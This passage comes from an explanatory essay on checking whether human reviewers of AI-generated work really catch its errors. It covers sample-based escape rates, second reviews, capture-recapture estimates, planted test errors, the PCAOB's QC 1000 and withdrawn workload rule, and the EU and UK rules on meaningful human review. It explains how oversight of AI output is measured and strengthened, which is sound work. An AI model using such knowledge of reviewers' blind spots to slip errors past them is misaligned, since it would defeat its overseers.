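A different 200 items would probably have given a slightly different answer. The 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 of every 100 samples, runs from roughly 1% to 6%. The real number of faulty items could therefore be anywhere from about 40 to about 240. (The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.6% to 5.4%, but it works badly with so few errors.)

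At 30 minutes per item, reviewing those 200 items a second time would take 100 hours. Reviewing 800 items would take 400 hours and, if the rate stayed at 3%, would narrow the interval to about 2% to 4.4%. Small samples also make it hard to detect a change quickly. If the next sample of 200 contained 12 faulty items, the estimated rate would have doubled, but the difference could still be due to chance. Even a sample of 200 with no errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

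The 3% escape rate depends on how many errors the AI made as well as how diligent the reviewers were, so even a careless reviewer could have had a 3% rate if the AI had made very few errors. To judge the reviewers' diligence, the organization also needs to know how many errors they caught. If they caught 80 real errors in the same quarter and let about 120 through, they found 40% of the total, though the uncertainty in the sample means the share could be anywhere from 25% to 67%.

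### What a second reviewer can miss

The interval accounts for chance in which items were sampled, but it is valid only if the second reviewer found every faulty item. If the second reviewer found only 60% of them, the sample contained 10 faulty items, and the estimated rate should be 5%.

One way to check is to have two people examine the same 200 items separately. Suppose one finds 6 faulty items and the other finds 5, with 3 on both lists. The second person found 3 of the first person's 6, which suggests that each careful review catches about half the faulty items. The estimated total number of faulty items is 6 × 5 / 3, or 10. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

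The calculation assumes that the two people miss different things. If both are good at spotting crashes and bad at spotting security flaws, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Both may also lack the same knowledge. A second reviewer who didn't know why the .NET pattern-matching library behaved as it did could easily have passed the change that Toub rejected.

Some errors show up only in use. An organization can catch some of these by re-examining the same sample six months later, along with the bug reports received since. It could also use an AI system for the second review, which would be much cheaper. But if the AI shares the blind spots of the system that wrote the code, it will report too few errors, so people would still need to check some of its results.

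Second reviews take experienced people away from the queue. Reviewers may also feel accused, especially if managers use the second reviews to rank individuals. But reviewers could learn from them what they missed. Monthly feedback would probably help less than the immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment, though reviewers would still find out much sooner than if they waited for a fault to surface.

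### Planted errors

An organization can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the work they review. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%.

Airports routinely test baggage screeners during ordinary shifts with software called threat image projection. The software occasionally adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It then tells the screener that the image was a test, whether or not they flagged it, and records any miss.

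The results apply only to the kinds of threat in the image library, and screeners may learn to recognize the images. The results also cover just one part of security. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered physical searches.

Planting errors for reviewers to find can change how well they search. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to give up sooner. Frequent planted threats may therefore keep airport screeners alert, but the airport would then overestimate how well the screeners would do without the tests.

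A software team would face the same problem. If real errors are rare, it should plant errors rarely to get a realistic measurement. At a rate of one planted error per hundred items, a reviewer who handles 20 items a week would see only about ten a year. That is too few to judge one person, but a team of 50 would produce about 500 results a year.

To run such a test, the team could copy a real change, reverse a condition or weaken one of its tests, and put it in the normal queue. A separate safeguard would have to stop the change from merging even if everyone approved it. The errors should resemble those AI systems make, including ones that pass automatic tests, because errors that are easy to spot will make reviewers look better than they are.

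Anthropic's test of permission requests worked similarly. Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but records of their clicks alone would have shown only a very high approval rate.

Planting errors to test reviewers can cause damage if the reviewers haven't agreed to the test. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota, without asking permission, sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, to see whether they would catch the flaws. In 2021 a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing, and volunteers had to recheck its earlier changes. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper.

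A company can avoid the worst of this by telling reviewers that it sometimes plants errors, without saying when, and by keeping the results out of performance evaluations. Reviewers still lose time on changes that nobody wanted, and one who finds something alarming may assume it is a test.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activity records | What the reviewer did on the screen | Activity may not involve any reading |
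| Second reviews | Errors in approved items | The second reviewer may miss them too |
| Planted errors | Share of known errors that reviewers catch | Real errors may be harder or rarer |

An organization can also combine the last two methods by planting a few errors in the sample it sends for second review. If the second reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, for example, the organization has some basis for adjusting the rate.

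### How outsiders check an audit

In the United States, a partner who did not work on an audit has to review its most important judgements and approve the release of the report. This is called an engagement quality review. The reviewing partner reads the papers and questions the team but doesn't repeat the tests, so the review could miss a test that was well documented but never performed.

Government-backed inspectors then examine some of the finished audits. According to the PCAOB, in about 40% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor had failed in at least one respect to obtain enough evidence for the opinion, an increase of six percentage points. The inspectors choose many audits for their risk, so the 40% figure can't be applied to all audits. An auditor can also reach the right conclusion with too little evidence, so a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's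 accounts were wrong.

The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* also requires each audit firm to inspect at least one finished audit by every partner in charge, on a regular cycle. A firm whose cycle is longer than three years has to justify it. At least one of the following must be unpredictable to the partner: which audit the firm will choose, which part of it inspectors will examine, or when they will do so. Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies should also monitor audits in progress, when there is still time to correct mistakes.

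The standard generally bars people from inspecting their own work, and it requires a firm that finds a flaw in its quality control to look for the cause. If partners kept missing errors because they had too many clients, the firm would in theory have to deal with the workload as well as the errors.

Unusually, the standard mentions time. Firms must aim to give everyone assigned to an audit, including the partner who does the second review, "the competence, objectivity, and time needed." Before taking on a client, a firm must consider whether it has or can get the resources to do the audit. Quality must also play a critical part in pay. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of hours, so an inspector would have to decide how much time was enough.

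A software company could copy much of this inspection system without a regulator. Each year it could inspect a few changes that each reviewer approved, chosen unpredictably, and look for causes of poor review, such as an overloaded team. But the audit evidence doesn't show how much such inspections improve diligence, and many auditors admitted to shortcuts even though they knew someone might inspect their files.

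### When QC 1000 takes effect

QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026, two and a half years after the PCAOB adopted it. The SEC approved the standard in September 2024, with a start date of December 2025. In August 2025 the PCAOB (2025) postponed that date by a year to give firms more time to prepare.

Firms objected to more than the date. According to the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), some said the detailed requirements added cost and complexity without improving audits enough to justify them. Some also warned that foreign firms might stop auditing US-listed companies. Investor groups accepted the delay but cautioned the board against using it to weaken the standard.

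The board amended the standard on 9 September 2026, and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November. The largest firms no longer need an outsider to evaluate their judgements about their own quality control, and firms have to look for similar flaws in other audits only when a flaw is serious enough. The PCAOB's (2026) list of changes doesn't include the requirement for enough time or the regular inspection of each partner's work, so these main internal checks seem to remain in place.

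### The withdrawn rule on workload

In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have made auditors' workloads public. The board withdrew it on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had decided whether to approve it (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025). Some later summaries still describe the rule as adopted, which is true but misleading, because it never took effect.

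The rule would have required firms that audit larger listed companies to report figures for the whole firm and for individual audits. The PCAOB listed eight areas for these figures, including workload, the involvement of partners and managers, training, experience and staff turnover. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) argued that investors can't see an auditor's work and need some way to compare audits before a failure. The board also expected the figures to help its inspectors choose which audits to examine.

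Audit firms mostly opposed publishing figures for individual audits. They said outsiders might misinterpret the numbers because they wouldn't know enough about each job. One critic feared that firms would try to keep their figures looking normal instead of finding better ways to audit. Supporters replied that investors had too little information to judge auditors, and one thought public workload figures would help job applicants choose a firm.

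The critics had a point that audit hours are hard to interpret. Persellin and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an industry body, that extra hours may mean the team is working carefully on a difficult problem or is overburdened. The CAQ still suggested in 2014 that auditors tell the client's audit committee, the part of its board that oversees the auditor, when staff work more than 40 hours a week. The committee could then ask the auditors which explanation applied.

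The proposed workload measure also had a weakness, because averaging could hide weeks of very long hours. According to TXCPA's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm and Engagement-Level Metrics Disclosures* (2025), the measure was average weekly hours, reported by quarter. An auditor who worked 80 hours a week for five weeks of a quarter and 45 hours a week for the other eight would average about 58. That is just below the 60 hours at which auditors in Persellin and colleagues' survey thought quality began to decline. Any hours that staff left off their timesheets would have lowered the average further.

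The PCAOB pulled the rule after talks with the SEC, whose leadership had changed under the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025). In June 2026 the board asked the public whether to revisit the subject, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard-Setting Priorities for the First Time* (2026) reports. In its response, CAQ (2026) advised against a new rule, saying the figures may have limited value outside discussions with audit committees.

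The subject is now only a PCAOB research project, with no date for a proposal. *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* says that PCAOB staff will ask firms which measures they already use, and ask investors and audit committees which they would find useful.

Britain has gone further in publishing figures, though only for whole firms. From 2025 its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, required firms that audit at least 20 companies of major public interest to report ten measures, including some on staffing. CAQ (2026) reported that the regulator published data on these measures alongside its 2026 review of audit quality. These figures can show that a firm is short of staff, but not whether a particular partner had time to read a particular file.

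### What EU law asks of human review

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or reject its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

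Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though one could reasonably argue that someone with 1.2 seconds per decision lacks the necessary support. Organizations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. Those logs may help an investigator, but the law doesn't generally require them to show how closely a person looked.

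The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. Both people could still confirm the match at a glance.

These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates. The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

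Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization can't avoid the restriction by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. EU regulators' guidance says that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

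The guidance doesn't set a minimum review time either, but considering all the relevant data takes some time. It also tells organizations assessing a system's risks to record how much human involvement there is. This is closer to requiring evidence of diligence, though an organization could describe a careful procedure that its staff don't follow.

Courts have examined whether people had a meaningful role in decisions that relied on software. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts after its software had flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement had been much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. The EU's highest court ruled the same year that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even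 though the lender makes the final choice.

### The UK's 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. They let organizations make significant automated decisions in more situations than before, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health records. People affected must be able to challenge a decision and have a person intervene.

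The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. It doesn't fully define meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. The UK's data protection regulator says in existing guidance that reviewers must do more than routinely apply the system's recommendation, and must have the authority to go against it.

| Rule | Does it ask for time? | Does it ask for authority? | Does it ask for evidence of diligence? |
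|---|---|---|---|
| QC 1000 (US audits) | Yes, but with no minimum | Yes, for people who run quality control | Yes, through inspections of finished work |
| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | Not by name | Yes | Mostly system logs |
| GDPR, article 22 | Not by name | Yes, in regulators' guidance | A record of how people are involved |
| UK 2025 Act | Not by name | Yes, in regulators' guidance | No specific test |

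All four require more than a person's presence, at least when read with regulators' guidance. But article 22 and the UK Act cover decisions about individuals, so they would rarely apply to a change in a software library. The AI Act covers code review only in unusual cases. Most software companies can therefore decide for themselves how much evidence of review to collect.

A regulator who wanted to test whether review was meaningful would probably start by asking how often reviewers overrule the system. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers are approving decisions without checking them, but careful reviewers would also rarely overrule a very accurate system. To find out which is happening, the regulator could have someone independent re-examine a random sample of the decisions.
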